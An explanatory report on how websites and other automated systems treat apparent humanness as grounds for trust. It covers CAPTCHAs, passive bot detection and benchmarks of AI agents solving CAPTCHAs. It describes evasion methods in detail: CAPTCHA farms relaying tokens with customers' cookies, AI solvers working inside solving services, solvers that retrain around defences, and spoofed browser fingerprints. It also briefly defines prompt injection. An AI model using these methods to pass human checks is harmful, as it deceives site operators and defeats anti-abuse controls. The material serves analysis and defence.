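# AI systems that treat apparent humanness of input as a sign of trust

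## Why a machine might trust input that looks human

Many automated systems give an input more access, belief or authority when it seems to come from a person. Examples include websites that give visitors a short test before they register, telephone banking systems that check for a live voice, and mail filters that weigh how a message is written. The software making these decisions cannot directly observe who or what is at the other end, so it relies on features that people usually produce and that programs, for a long time, mostly could not.

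The relying system is the automated system that receives the input and decides how much trust to grant it. A humanness signal is any feature of the input that the relying system treats as evidence that a person produced it.

Account registration is an everyday example. The test is usually a CAPTCHA, which is automated and meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *C-FRAME*, a study of attacks on CAPTCHAs with data from 2023, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues worked out the usual sequence from the documentation of six commercial services. When a visitor opens the sign-up page, a script from the CAPTCHA company loads and records behaviour such as mouse movements. The company's server may also send a puzzle. The script sends back a summary of the behaviour, along with the answer to any puzzle, and receives a token, a string of characters that represents the company's assessment of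 the session. The browser submits this token with the form. The website's server then sends the token to the CAPTCHA company, which returns either a yes or no or a risk score. The site's developers decide what score is good enough.

The relying system here is the website's server, and the signal is the puzzle answer and recorded behaviour, reduced to one token. The site grants an account, which allows its holder to post, vote, send messages and claim a trial offer. "Trust" here means only granting that account. It is close to what Schneier calls social trust in *AI and Trust* (2025), the reliance on predictable behaviour that lets strangers deal with one another, as opposed to the trust between friends.

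### From looking human to being allowed

A site that registers the visitor has moved through a chain of inferences, which its developers may never have written down:

1. The input looks human.
2. So a person made it.
3. So it is the right person.
4. So the request is acceptable.

Programs can produce input that looks human. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), an annual count by a company that blocks automated traffic, describes bots that pose as the Chrome browser to pass for legitimate visitors. A browser's name is a weak signal because any program can send it, but Thales also observed bots adjusting the timing of their interactions and changing the technical details websites use to recognise a browser.

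A real person can be the wrong person. Cloudflare (2026), a network company that carries about a fifth of web traffic, describes in its threat report how attackers use malicious software to copy live session tokens, the data that keep a browser logged in after its owner has entered a password and a second code. The thief may be every bit as human as the owner, and the site treats the session as one that has already passed. The same report covers North Korean operatives who hold remote jobs under false names and keep their work laptops in American homes, so that location checks pass. (Where they use faked video to get through an interview, they deceive a human recruiter, which is a different problem from a machine's misplaced trust.)

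A person who is who they claim to be can still make an unacceptable request. Amazon Flex is a delivery service whose drivers pick jobs from a live list, and some have used bots to grab jobs before other drivers can. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 6,739 requests to solve CAPTCHAs on Flex pages. A driver who uses a bot this way is human and may well be the enrolled account holder, but is still cheating the other drivers.

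CAPTCHA farms pay people, mostly in poorer countries, to pass tests for customers who run bots. The farm sends the token from each solved puzzle to the customer, whose bot submits it with the form. The token is genuine evidence that a person passed the test, but not that this person is the visitor or that the visitor wants only one account rather than ten thousand. To measure the trade, Nguyen and colleagues ran software that posed as workers at two farms and made each puzzle request fail, so as not to assist any attack. In 92 days they logged 425,257 requests against 1,417 sites. About 255,000 concerned Twitter, and most of those were attempts to create bot accounts.

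The reasoning is also unreliable in reverse, because a request that no person typed may be harmless or even welcome. The same data include 7,064 requests connected with downloading government records, and 19 from people or services trying to get personal details removed from people-search sites.

Humanness, identity and authority are separate questions. Humanness is whether a person produced the input, identity is which person did, and authority is what that person may order. A caller can clearly be human and the account holder's husband, yet have no right to move her money. Some systems are meant to check only one of these. When Reddit announced checks on suspicious accounts in March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the aim was to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", as quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification'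 Requirements* (2026).

AI agents make the difference between humanness and authority harder to ignore. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending mail, usually for someone. An agent that orders shoes for its owner fails any test of humanness, though it may have the owner's full authority for the purchase. The opposite happens in prompt injection, where an attacker places text in material that an AI reads, and the AI obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user, even though the text has no authority. Schneier classes this as an attack on integrity, since the model fails to tell legitimate data from malicious commands.

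### Why the signal once worked

Online services trusted input that looked human largely for economic reasons, even though that inference can fail in many ways. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes an implicit bargain behind free online services, in which the provider assumes that each user is an individual who supports the service by looking at advertisements. Someone who registers thousands of mail accounts to send spam breaks that bargain. CAPTCHAs made this harder by requiring a little human attention, which is scarce, for every account. A person with bad intentions could always pass a CAPTCHA, but could not easily pass fifty thousand of them in a morning.

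This is also why humanness signals offered some protection against the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants. Faking a single vote or review is easy, but faking a crowd of participants used to require nearly as many real people.

Software could imitate people, but this was seldom profitable. Motoyama and colleagues tested a program written to defeat reCAPTCHA, a widely used test, and found that it solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, compared with 75 to 90% for people. Repeated failures gave such programs away, and a site could switch to a new puzzle faster than an attacker could write a new solver. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to develop and worked 30% of the time would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than human labour at 50 cents per thousand puzzles.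 The operator of one solving service told them that he had tried automation and that it was "a big waste of time."

But people could be paid to solve CAPTCHAs, which limited what the test could protect. An advertisement from 2006 implied a price of about $10 per thousand solutions. By 2010 some services charged $1, and the farms that Nguyen and colleagues found more than a decade later charged between $1 and $4. At those prices, all 425,257 requests in their data would have cost the customers between $425 and $1,700. So even before AI could do the work, a CAPTCHA acted much like a small fee. It deterred abuse worth less per attempt than the fraction of a cent a solution cost, which includes a great deal of spam, but it did little to protect concert tickets.

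Motoyama and colleagues allowed that a technological breakthrough could make software competitive again. A general-purpose model that can read an unfamiliar puzzle is such a breakthrough, because nobody has to pay for a new solver each time a site changes its test. Producing text no longer takes much effort either. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* gives the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that closed to submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-written. The readers there were human editors, but the same applies to any system that receives text, because the effort of writing had kept the volume down without anyone noticing how much depended on it.

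### What a pass is worth

How much should a relying system conclude from a passed test? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a person made the attempt divided by the probability that a bot did:

**odds of a person after a pass = odds before the test × (share of people who pass ÷ share of bots that pass)**

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a pass points towards a person.

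Suppose that people make 70% of the attempts at a test and bots make the rest, and that people pass 90% of the time and bots 5%. Before the test, the odds that an attempt comes from a person are 70 to 30. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 90 ÷ 5 = 18, which gives 42 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98. If a site registers everyone who passes, about one in 43 of those registrations will be a bot.

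If people make only 40% of attempts and bots pass 85% of the time, the starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the likelihood ratio drops to 90 ÷ 85, about 1.06. The odds after a pass are roughly 0.71, so solving the puzzle takes the visitor's time but raises the probability that they are human only from 0.40 to about 0.41.

These figures are illustrative, not measured. Two things changed between the two cases and should be considered separately. The table gives the probability that a visitor who passes is a person, assuming that people pass 90% of the time in every case.

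| People's share of attempts | Bots pass 5% | Bots pass 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 6% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

If bots rarely pass the test, a fall in the human share from 70% to 40% makes a pass only modestly less reliable as a sign of a human, while better imitation by bots makes it much less reliable. But even a strong test isn't enough once people become rare, as the bottom row shows, and that case is more plausible than it looks. Bots can also reach a high pass rate without clever software, by buying their tokens from a farm.

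Engineers describe such tests by their error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors or machines that a check lets through (5% in the opening example), and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine people it turns away (10% in that example). If a check produces a score, its operator can move the threshold to lower one rate, but this raises the other. The equal error rate is the value of the two rates at the threshold where they match. Lower is better, and it is useful for comparing detectors. But it doesn't account for how many attempts come from machines, so even if a detector has an excellent equal error rate, most of the attempts it passes can still come from machines.

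### How much of the traffic is machine-made

The chance that a given piece of web traffic comes from a person has been falling. Thales puts automated traffic at 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. It classes 40% of the total as bad bots and 13% as benign automation such as search engines, which leaves 47% for people. Thales has a commercial interest in these figures, because the page offering the report also advertises its bot-blocking product. Its figures for AI traffic include only systems that identify themselves or trip a security rule, so they miss any that do neither.

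A newer figure is higher and more disputed. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content and attributed the rise to AI agents, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Cloudflare sells a service that lets publishers charge for automated access. *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the percentage covers only requests for HTML, the text of web pages, and that the same public dashboard shows about two-thirds human traffic when set to count all requests. The numbers can both be right, because a person's browser fetches images and scripts along with each page, while many crawlers take only the text.

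The objection to blaming agents seems stronger. In its review of the previous year, Cloudflare (2025) attributed 4.5% of HTML requests to Google's crawler and 4.2% to all other AI bots. Counting requests also exaggerates the number of machine "visitors", because one person's question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches, as a researcher points out in IBM's *The web's top user?*.

These figures suggest that machines make about half of page requests, but that total includes search crawlers that announce themselves and never try to open an account. The number to use in Bayes' rule is the share of machines among attempts at a specific action, such as logging in, and this varies enormously. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that bots make 94% of the login attempts on Cloudflare's network. That corresponds to the bottom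 row of the table, where even after a test that stops 19 bots in 20, the odds that a visitor who passes is human are little better than even.

### Reliance that nobody chose

A site that installs a CAPTCHA checks explicitly for humans. Someone decided to run the test, picked a threshold, and can look up how many visitors failed. Reddit's scheme is also explicit. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that accounts showing signs of automation get a prompt to verify, at first through passkeys or Face ID, and may face restrictions if they fail. Reddit also labels accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026).

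Other systems depend on humanness although no designer chose it as a criterion. They were built around input from people, and their rules make sense only while the input still comes from people. One example is a shop's forecasting software that treats page views as demand without checking whether the shopper is human. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), the web summary of Thales' findings, describes bots that continuously query prices and availability and so create false signs of demand. A less obvious example is a language model that gives more weight to a sentence because it sounds like its user, which its developers may have worked to prevent.

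The news-sharing site Digg ranked stories by votes, which are informative only if they come from many separate people. It checked explicitly for bots, and its vote count treated every account that got past those checks as a person with an opinion. Automated accounts arrived within hours of the site's relaunch. Digg banned tens of thousands of them and brought in outside detection services, but "none of it was enough", its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said in remarks quoted by Slashdot. The vote count had no defence of its own against the bots that got through. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* reported in March 2026 that the company was shrinking to a small core team. Mezzell blamed the bots and also Digg's failure to win users from established rivals.

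Implicit reliance is harder to measure than an explicit check. It has no threshold to raise and no log of rejected visitors, and often nobody is responsible for it. One way to detect it is to change how human an input seems, keep its content the same, and see whether the system's response changes.

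## CAPTCHAs: tests that people should pass and programs should fail

The theory behind CAPTCHAs comes from von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), who borrowed it from cryptography. Some encryption is safe only because nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers, so a method for breaking it could also be a discovery about factoring. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed basing a test on an unsolved AI problem in the same way, so that a program that often passed the test could be used to solve the problem. They called this a win-win situation because websites can tell people from programs while the problem stays unsolved, and AI advances if attackers solve it.

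The argument holds only if the puzzle rests on an unsolved problem and attackers have no easier way past it. CAPTCHA farms are an easier way, and paying people to solve puzzles does nothing to solve the underlying problem. Some puzzles in use don't rest on a hard problem either. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one in which the visitor turns a round piece of a photograph until it matches the ring around it. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote a short script, using mathematics from the 1970s, that solved all ten of their test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven right. GPT-4o and Grok got one each, about what guessing among the eight possible answers would give. A site operator who tested this puzzle only against GPT-4o and Grok would wrongly conclude that it was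 fairly safe.

### What the token proves

In one kind of CAPTCHA, a visitor drags a piece of a picture into a gap. The CAPTCHA company's server chose the picture, so it has the gap's position. The visitor's browser sends back the piece's final position and, on many services, a record of how the piece moved there. If the position is close enough to the gap and any movement record looks acceptable, the server issues the token that the website needs before it opens the account.

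The token is evidence that an acceptable answer came back before the challenge expired, but not of who or what produced it. For *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), Teoh, Lin and colleagues joined the solving service 2Captcha as a worker and intercepted its jobs. One job, reproduced on the paper's project page, identifies the target site to the CAPTCHA company and gives the worker 120 seconds. The service can also pass on the customer's cookies and network address, so the worker and the customer's bot look like one visitor. A website that accepts tokens only from the address where someone solved the puzzle would still let this bot in.

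Teoh and colleagues connected their own AI solver as a worker on a service meant to sell human labour. The solver completed 70.6% of the puzzles it received over 30 days.

### From distorted letters to moving pieces

The first CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how neural networks came to read such text better than people, and by 2014 automated tools read it correctly more than 99% of the time. Websites moved on to grids of photographs and asked visitors to pick out the traffic lights or bicycles. When programs learned to recognise those too, CAPTCHA companies added puzzles with rules and movement, such as rotating an object or matching icons. A program might recognise every object on the screen and still fail to carry out an instruction that takes several steps.

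AI agents can follow instructions over several steps, but in early 2025 they did it poorly. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) introduced 225 interactive puzzles of 20 types and used them to test agents that controlled a web browser. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and one using GPT-4o solved 5.7%. The agents' scores are rough because each agent went through the 20 types only once. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, so 40% probably means eight puzzles out of 20.

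The gap closed quickly for some puzzle types. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that required selecting an animal. Models passed 80 to 90% of the time on Bingo, a harder type in which the solver swaps two cells to complete a row.

Part of the original gap came from the software around the models. *CaptchaAgent* (2026), a paper from October, reports a score of 46.8% on the same benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro, up from 25.0% in the original test. Across three older models, the new software raised scores by 21 to 26 percentage points. A low score on a benchmark like this can therefore mean that a model cannot solve the puzzles, or only that it lacks good enough tools for clicking and dragging.

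### HLL: ten kinds of puzzle and three added difficulties

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", is a more detailed test published in June. It covers ten types of puzzle, including typing distorted text, moving sliders, clicking icons in a given order and restoring a scrambled picture. It tested eight models as agents. Each model looked at the page, took an action and looked again, repeating this until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps.

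On clean pages with ordinary settings, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.0% of puzzles on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 73.8%, GPT-5.4 passed 70.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 35.4%. The three weakest models passed between 9.4% and 20.2%.

Song and colleagues then made the test harder in three ways. They placed the puzzles on cluttered pages, with irrelevant or misleading content around them. For five of the families they made harder variants, for example by shrinking the slider's handle and demanding a more exact position. For eight families they also checked the action trace, the record of clicks and drags that led to the answer. An attempt then succeeds only if it meets both conditions:

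**success = (answer is correct) × (trace is acceptable)**

Each term is 1 or 0. The rules for the trace differ by family. In a slider puzzle, the piece must slide to its position rather than jump there. If a puzzle uses clicks, they must not form an implausibly regular pattern.

The table shows the average percentage of puzzles that each of the five strongest models passed. The last two tests cover fewer families, so the figure before each arrow is the model's average for those same families on clean pages with ordinary settings.

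| Model | Clean pages | Cluttered pages | Harder variants | Trace checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.8 → 62.0 | 88.0 → 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7 → 24.0 | 71.3 → 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 → 37.0 | 65.8 → 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 47.0 → 9.0 | 51.0 → 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 32.6 → 6.0 | 29.6 → 5.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that current agents "remain brittle". The clutter results give this little support, since clutter lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 11 points and didn't lower GPT-5.4's. The harder variants support it better, and the trace checks support it best. With those checks, Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 10% on sliders and from 97% to zero on scrambled pictures, even though it could work out how to solve nearly all of the puzzles.

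Whether an agent counts as brittle also depends on whether you want it to pass. Someone who wants an agent to book a hotel room needs it to get through nearly every time, so a model that passes a quarter of trace-checked puzzles is useless for that. The website needs the agent to fail nearly every time, but if it allows five attempts, each with an independent 23.8% chance of success, Opus 4.6 gets in about 74% of the time. On the clean puzzles, the model passes about as often as people do in other benchmarks, so a pass is almost no evidence that the visitor is human.

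The paper doesn't state how many puzzles each model attempted, and GPT-5.4's score on sliders rose from 68.5% to 100% when the page became cluttered, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance. More seriously, the paper reports no human scores. A trace check that stops three-quarters of agents is valuable if it passes nearly all people but much less so if it rejects a third of them, and HLL doesn't show which is the case. Song and colleagues also set their own rules in a simulator, and commercial services may use stricter or looser ones.

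The strongest evidence for "brittle" held for about four months, until stronger models were tested. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reports their results on trace-checked HLL puzzles from nine families. With software designed for the task, GPT-5.5 passed 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.6%. Much of the improvement came from the models themselves. In an existing agent program called MobileAgent, the pass rate rose from 38.9% with Opus 4.6 to 61.1% with Opus 4.8, and from 11.1% with GPT-5.4 to 66.7% with GPT-5.5. The program around the model still mattered a great deal, as GPT-5.5 passed only 26.7% in the least successful of the four tested.

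Reports on the newest models are mixed. GPT-6 passed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). In the same month, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) highlighted a transcript released by Anthropic, in which one of its most powerful models tried to pick the odd shape out of a set and went over the same images so many times that the challenge expired. These reports are compatible, because one success and one failure are little evidence of how often either model would pass.

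### When the website changes the puzzle

CAPTCHA companies have traditionally responded by replacing a puzzle once programs can solve it. Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that when every solver was a custom program, a site could replace its puzzle faster than the attacker could respond. hCaptcha still relies on this approach. In a February 2026 report, quoted by the United Nations University (UNU), the company says that its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI.

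General-purpose models weaken that defence because they can attempt puzzles they weren't trained on. The solver built by Teoh and colleagues passed 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types without any training on them. Its 70.6% pass rate inside 2Captcha is stronger evidence, because those puzzles were new to it and came from live customers. On the benchmark, 27% of its wrong answers were nearly right, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count off by one, according to the project page for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*.

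A solver can also learn from the puzzles it attempts. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, paired a fast image classifier with a slower general model. The classifier handles familiar pictures. When its confidence is low, the general model answers instead, and the classifier trains on that answer. Together they identified 85.4% of pictures correctly across 16 kinds of object, better than either model alone, though this figure measures accuracy on pictures, not the share of whole puzzles passed. The classifier usually learned a new kind of object after one or two puzzles, without human labelling.

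Salman and Bicakci also simulated a CAPTCHA company that alters its images to confuse the fast model. The first alteration cut the model's accuracy from 83% to zero. The slow model could still read the images, and retraining the fast model on its answers brought accuracy back up to 65%. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, the solver recovered each time. The slow model was right only about 70% of the time, yet retraining on its answers worked as well as retraining on perfectly correct ones. The simulation covered only photograph-grid puzzles, and a real company could change the type of puzzle instead of altering the images.

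Training also helps models solve new types of CAPTCHA, partly by fixing problems that have little to do with vision. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) started with a small open model that passed only 11.4% of 4,000 interactive puzzles, mainly because it submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts. After training on similar puzzles, it passed 71.7%, while three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training raised a larger open model's score from 39.3% to 84.2% on a different set of puzzles, where GPT-5.4 scored 56.8%.

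The best evidence for the defenders comes from 27 new puzzle types that Liu and colleagues designed, many of which rely on motion, depth or shadows. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while the best agent, using GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. Letting a model reason more barely improved its results.

Some of that gap comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash failed more than 70% of a trial batch and people passed more than 90%. But models from other companies also failed, which this selection did not guarantee, so the weakness was real and widely shared at the time. Liu and colleagues saw agents look at the right part of the screen and then do the wrong thing, such as pressing the submit button on a jigsaw without moving a piece. The weakness may not last, because these mistakes look like the kind that training removed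 in the *CaptchaArena* experiment, although that experiment didn't test the new types.

### The price of a pass

A defender of CAPTCHAs can accept all of this and reply that the test was already just a small fee for attackers before AI could solve it. On this view, the test works if it costs attackers more than they gain, so the price of a pass matters more than the pass rate.

In early 2026, services that employ people to solve CAPTCHAs charged about $0.50 to $2 per thousand solutions. The job that Teoh and colleagues intercepted lists a rate of 0.001, which would be $1 per thousand if the unit is dollars. AI solvers that call a commercial model have cost more. Salman and Bicakci put the cost of Teoh and colleagues' solver at $24 per thousand solutions, and that of another system, Oedipus, at $30 to $130 per thousand. An attacker could therefore still hire people for less than a tenth of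 the price of using these AI solvers.

Solvers that run on the attacker's own hardware could undercut those people. Salman and Bicakci's slower model takes 225 milliseconds per picture, so it would need about two seconds for a grid of nine. If a suitable graphics processor rents for $1 an hour, the model could process roughly 1,800 grids in that hour, at about 56 cents per thousand. The fast model would cost even less. This estimate leaves out failed attempts and page-loading time, so it shows only that the two prices are now in the same range.

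Liu and colleagues make the strongest economic claim, that their new puzzles make automated attacks "financially ruinous". In their tests, GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run and passed 5.9% of the puzzles, and the models with heavy reasoning took between 16 and 77 minutes on a single puzzle. But Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.2% for a total of $6.50. An attacker would choose the cheaper model, or skip AI and send the puzzles to a CAPTCHA farm, where human workers should do about as well as the people in the study, who passed 98.8%.

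Harder puzzles take longer to solve, which makes farms more expensive. Liu and colleagues' participants needed 31 seconds on average. At that speed, a thousand puzzles take 8.6 hours, so at $2 per thousand a worker would earn about 23 cents an hour even if the service kept nothing. Prices would presumably have to rise. The defence that a CAPTCHA only needs to raise costs is therefore partly right, but harder puzzles also take up the time of every honest visitor, who isn't compensated.

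### What puzzles cost people

If a million visitors to a website each spend 31 seconds on a CAPTCHA, they spend about 8,600 hours in total. Solving times vary widely by type of CAPTCHA. Teoh and colleagues compare their solver with human times ranging from 3.1 to 42 seconds. The solver's median times were 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, so speed alone would not have distinguished it from a person.

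Reported failure rates for people depend heavily on the puzzles and on who takes them. In the three benchmarks with human scores, people failed 6.7%, 5.9% and 1.2% of the time. These figures probably understate how often people fail, because the human score in *CaptchaArena* comes from two annotators, and Liu and colleagues had already dropped the types that people found difficult. A study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023 found much worse results with existing CAPTCHAs. As 爱范儿 summarises it, people were right 50 to 85% of the time on the types that allowed a comparison, while bots in earlier research had been right 85 to 100% of the time. The people and the bots did not take the same test side by side, but if the figures are roughly correct, passing one of those puzzles was slightly better evidence of a bot than of a person.

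Disabled visitors carry more of this burden. A blind person cannot solve any of the picture puzzles described above and needs the site to offer an alternative, such as an audio recording. Someone with a tremor may understand a slider puzzle but be unable to stop the slider within a few pixels of the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may affect disabled people disproportionately, but leave alternative formats to future work. None of the three human scores is broken down by disability, so the averages of 93 to 99% don't show how often people who can't see the picture or hold a pointer steady would pass.

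The two changes that hurt AI agents most in HLL were tighter tolerances and trace checks, and both could add to this problem. A smaller target is harder to hit for a person with unsteady hands as well as for a model. HLL also rejects a slider that jumps to its destination, and a person who controls the pointer by voice or keyboard may cause the same jump.

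## Judging visitors by their browser and movements

Many websites now classify visitors from information that their browsers send anyway, and use a puzzle only for doubtful cases or not at all. This method, called passive detection, takes almost none of the visitor's time. Turnstile, Cloudflare's version, runs nearly 3 billion times a day. But passive detection can misjudge people, and they may never learn why a page refused them.

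### From a page view to a decision

A script in the web page reads details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and time zone, which form the browser fingerprint. The script may also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, which forms the behavioural fingerprint. The server already has the visitor's network address, which often shows whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre.

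*Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes how one of Cloudflare's detectors handles the behavioural data. Its script records pointer movements, the rhythm of typing (though not which keys) and whether the page is visible, and sends these to Cloudflare's servers at regular intervals. Small programs there look for contradictions, such as typing while no text field is selected or pointer activity that doesn't fit the time the page was on screen. They can raise warnings, which feed into the visitor's bot score. Refreshing the page doesn't clear the record, so a bot has to behave plausibly for a whole visit.

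The website's owner decides what to do with the score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 returns a number from 0.0 (probably a bot) to 1.0 (probably a person), and owners can set a stricter threshold for a login than for a blog comment, according to Agentpedia. Cloudflare's scores run from 1 to 99, and requests that score below the documented threshold of 30 count as automated, according to AIMultiple. A website can admit visitors with high scores, give doubtful ones a puzzle and block the rest.

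The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a visitor is a bot, blocking makes sense when

**p × cost of admitting a bot > (1 − p) × cost of turning away a person**

If a shop loses $20 when it turns away a customer and 10 cents when a bot copies its prices, it should block only visitors who are more than 99.5% likely to be bots. If a bot would instead cost it $20 in fraud, the threshold drops to 50%.

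### When the browser is real

Older bots were easier to catch because they imitated a browser crudely or not at all. *Cap* (tiagozip, 2026) gives sample verdicts from the open-source detector of the same name. The detector gives no token to a simple script that never runs the page's code. It also blocks browsers that carry a marker of automation and browsers whose details contradict one another, such as a window reported as larger than its screen.

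An AI agent that works inside its owner's browser gives few of these signs, because the browser is genuine, its details are consistent and the network address belongs to a home. Attackers can get a similar result with open-source tools. UNU describes tools that change dozens of signals in the browser's own code so that its fingerprint matches an ordinary person's browser. If the browser looks ordinary, the website has to rely more on what the visitor does.

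### FP-Agent: seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 undergraduates on a website built to record visitors' browser details and behaviour. Each agent was run 1,000 times: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. The students used their own computers and contributed 546 sessions. Both groups did the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum.

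Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It labeled each session as either "human" or one of the seven agents. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine how often a label is right with how many of the sessions that should get the label do get it. A perfect score is 1. For the last three columns, they trained the classifier on only two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

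| Data used | All tasks familiar | New task: forum | New task: shopping | New task: flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Browser details look like weak evidence here mainly because the classifier confused agents with one another. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud. An agent installed on a student's laptop might well have had the student's fingerprint, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that such overlap wouldn't occur in practice.

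The behavioural differences were crude. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the screen. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern left average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, much shorter than the students' gaps, while ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent's browser sometimes identified its computer as a Mac, but the agent still pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut. *Whose Agent Are You?*, another paper from 2026, also found that behaviour separated agents well, but it describes Skyvern's use of mouse and keyboard as human-like, so results for a given agent can vary between studies.

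The near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The test set held only about 110 human sessions, so even if the classifier made no errors on them, it could still wrongly reject as many as 3% of human sessions in general. If sessions from the same student fell into both the training and the test sets, the test was also easier than classifying people who weren't in the training data. With behaviour alone, the classifier did much worse on new tasks, since filling in a flight form involves different typing and scrolling from writing a forum reply. Its scores levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of data and after three minutes with behaviour alone, and most people finish logging in sooner than that.

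Wang and colleagues then turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent the seven agents back to the website. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identified itself, as it appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The other six agents completed their tasks. FP-Agent detected all seven, but it had been trained on these same agents. The result doesn't show how well Cloudflare's paid products would have done.

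### Vendors testing their rivals

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five commercial bot detectors, including the company's own, Proof of Human, on 150 bot sessions each. Proof of Human had the highest detection rate, about 87%. Next were reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, which Roundtable says also use behaviour. Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, which rely mainly on device and network details, had the lowest rates, down to 33%. Only a third of the sessions were in the AI agent category, so these totals don't show how well each system detects agents in particular.

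hCaptcha's score is probably too generous. It shows a puzzle when it is unsure about a visitor, and Roundtable counted every such session as a detection unless an AI agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try, although most could easily solve the puzzles when they did. Roundtable therefore treats the result as an upper bound. An agent whose owner told it to solve any puzzle it met would probably get through more often.

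Roundtable controlled the tests and had a commercial interest in its rivals' scores. The samples are also small, with 10 trials for each combination of task and bot type. A detector that catches 26% of sessions on average would still miss all 10 about one time in 20. The totals are more reliable, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap as wide as 33% to 87%.

*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) covers a similar test by Resemble AI. Six rival tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, while Resemble AI's own detector flagged at least 98.8%. Rijo points out that the company didn't report the sample size or how often people were mistaken for agents. Without that error rate, a high detection rate means little, as with HLL's trace checks. Roundtable acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't include this error rate either.

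### How often websites stop a bot

A good detector protects only the websites that use it. In June 2026, DataDome, another company that sells bot protection, sent 10 kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular websites. According to its *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026), published that September, 65.3% of the websites stopped none of the bots and 2.4% stopped all of them. Only 5.5% stopped every basic bot, and 3.1% stopped every bot that used a real browser.

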